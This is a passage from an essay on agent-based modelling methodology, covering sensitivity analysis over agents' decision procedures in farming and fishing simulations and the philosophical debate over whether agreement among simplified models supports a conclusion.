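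The ranking also depends on the map of where the fish live, and with a different map the adaptive rules did no better than the others. The held-out data from 2015 and 2016 are a weak test of how boats would respond to a new policy, because those years were much like the years before. Carrella and colleagues would have preferred to test the rules on data from after a large policy change.

### The procedure as a source of variance

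Sensitivity analysis usually means changing a model's numerical settings and measuring how much the output varies. Because a decision procedure is not a number, a modeller can instead list several procedures and run the model with each one, in combination with the other factors that might affect the output.

In *Increasing behavioral richness and managing structural uncertainty in social-ecological system agent-based models*, Magliocca, Pathak and colleagues (2024) did this for simulated farmers in Alabama, who choose what to grow and whether to irrigate. They combined five ways of judging options with three kinds of social network and three sets of price and rainfall conditions, and ran each of the 45 combinations 30 times.

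Spread here is the variance in the number of farmers choosing each option, divided by the median. With steady prices and rainfall, spread reached 77% when the way farmers judged options was varied and 31% when the network was varied. With fluctuating prices, varying the network had the larger effect, producing a spread of up to 399%, compared with 171% for varying how farmers judged options.

The reversal came from risk-sensitive farmers. When prices fluctuated, nearly 90% of them gave up farming if they learned only from their neighbours, compared with about 12% if they also learned from others who grew the same things. No satisficing farmers gave up under any conditions. A modeller who compared the procedures under only one network would have missed most of this.

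The 77% reflects changes to the utility function as well as to the decision procedure. Two of the five ways of judging options are still profit maximization and change only the farmer's attitude to risk, which is part of the utility function. The swap also replaced only part of how the farmers decided, because all of them could repeat their last choice or copy others instead of judging the options.

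Aggregate data often can't show which decision procedure people use. Magliocca and colleagues describe a study by Sanga and co-authors, who fitted four rules to the number of farmers in northern India adopting various practices and could not rule out either utility maximization or random choice. In Alabama, a version of a model in which farmers could switch between procedures correctly classified 91.4% of land parcels as irrigated or not, according to an estimated map. But the map showed irrigation on only 40 of 2,172 parcels, so a program that never predicted irrigation would have scored 98.2%. The version with switching correctly identified 5 of the 40 irrigated parcels. When several procedures fit about equally well, the modeller should keep them all and report the range of results.

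### Agreement among false models

There are infinitely many decision procedures, and every one that a modeller can program is a simplification. It isn't obvious why agreement among five false models should make a finding more credible.

In his classic 1966 defence of comparing models, the population biologist Richard Levins argued that if models that simplify in different ways all lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications. In his phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that this works reliably only if we know that at least one of the models is true (recounted in Weisberg, 2005, *Robustness Analysis*). Otherwise, the models may all lead to the same false result. Levins answered that observation still plays a part, both in choosing the core of the models and in testing their predictions.

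Weisberg defends a more limited claim, using a standard model of predators and prey. Averaged over time, the numbers of predators $P$ and prey $V$ are

$$P = \frac{r}{a}, \qquad V = \frac{m}{ab}$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, $a$ measures how easily predators catch prey, and $b$ measures how many new predators each catch supports. With $r=1$, $m=0.5$ and $a=b=0.1$, there are 10 predators and 50 prey. A pesticide that harms both might lower $r$ to 0.8 and raise $m$ to 0.7. That leaves 8 predators and 70 prey, so the prey gain from the poison.

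Now suppose the land can support at most 200 prey. The populations no longer cycle forever, but the pesticide still raises the prey from 50 to 70 and lowers the predators from 7.5 to 5.2. Weisberg looks for the structure that such models share and puts it into a conditional: other things being equal, if prey growth mainly controls the number of predators and predator deaths mainly control the number of prey, then a general pesticide will favour the prey. Our confidence in the conditional comes from earlier evidence that equations of this kind can represent real populations, and the agreement between models only helps us find it. To apply it, we still have to show that a particular pair of species fits the description.

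Weisberg adds that if a sufficiently varied set of models shares a structure, the real system very likely has it too. This is the weakest part of the reply, because most of the modellers in the survey gave their agents goals, and that shared choice may reflect how modellers work more than how people decide.

Stating the finding conditionally does, however, remove the need to test an endless list of procedures. If boats that caught 9.4 tonnes before the closure make at least three quarters of their later trips to the second-best ground, they lose at most 15%. This follows by arithmetic for every procedure, including those nobody has thought of. Finding out whether real boats would make that many trips there requires a trial closure, because further simulation can't show it.

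Philosophers still disagree about how strongly agreement among models supports a hypothesis. Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that it can provide support under the same conditions as agreement among experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that a leading explanation of why robustness supports a hypothesis extends to models. McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) renewed the older criticism that what a model implies is a matter of logic, and learning a logical truth should not change a perfect reasoner's confidence.

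In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen replies that modellers are not perfect reasoners and often don't know which assumptions a result needs until they try to derive it without them. Deriving the result without an assumption that seemed necessary should raise their confidence that the remaining assumptions produce it, but they learn almost nothing if they already expected the assumption to be irrelevant. Lehtinen concedes that any support this gives to claims about the real world is indirect and may never be strong.

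On this account, a modeller learns little by replacing softmax with epsilon-greedy error when everyone expects the two to agree, and learns more by testing a procedure that doesn't compare values. The habitual boats alone refuted the claim that the procedure makes no difference, but agreement among the other fleets could not have proved it. Four of the five fleets in the first table lose less than 15%, but that doesn't make the conclusion 80% likely, because the five weren't drawn at random from all possible procedures. The modeller could raise the count to 14 out of 15 just by adding ten fleets with different levels of epsilon-greedy noise.
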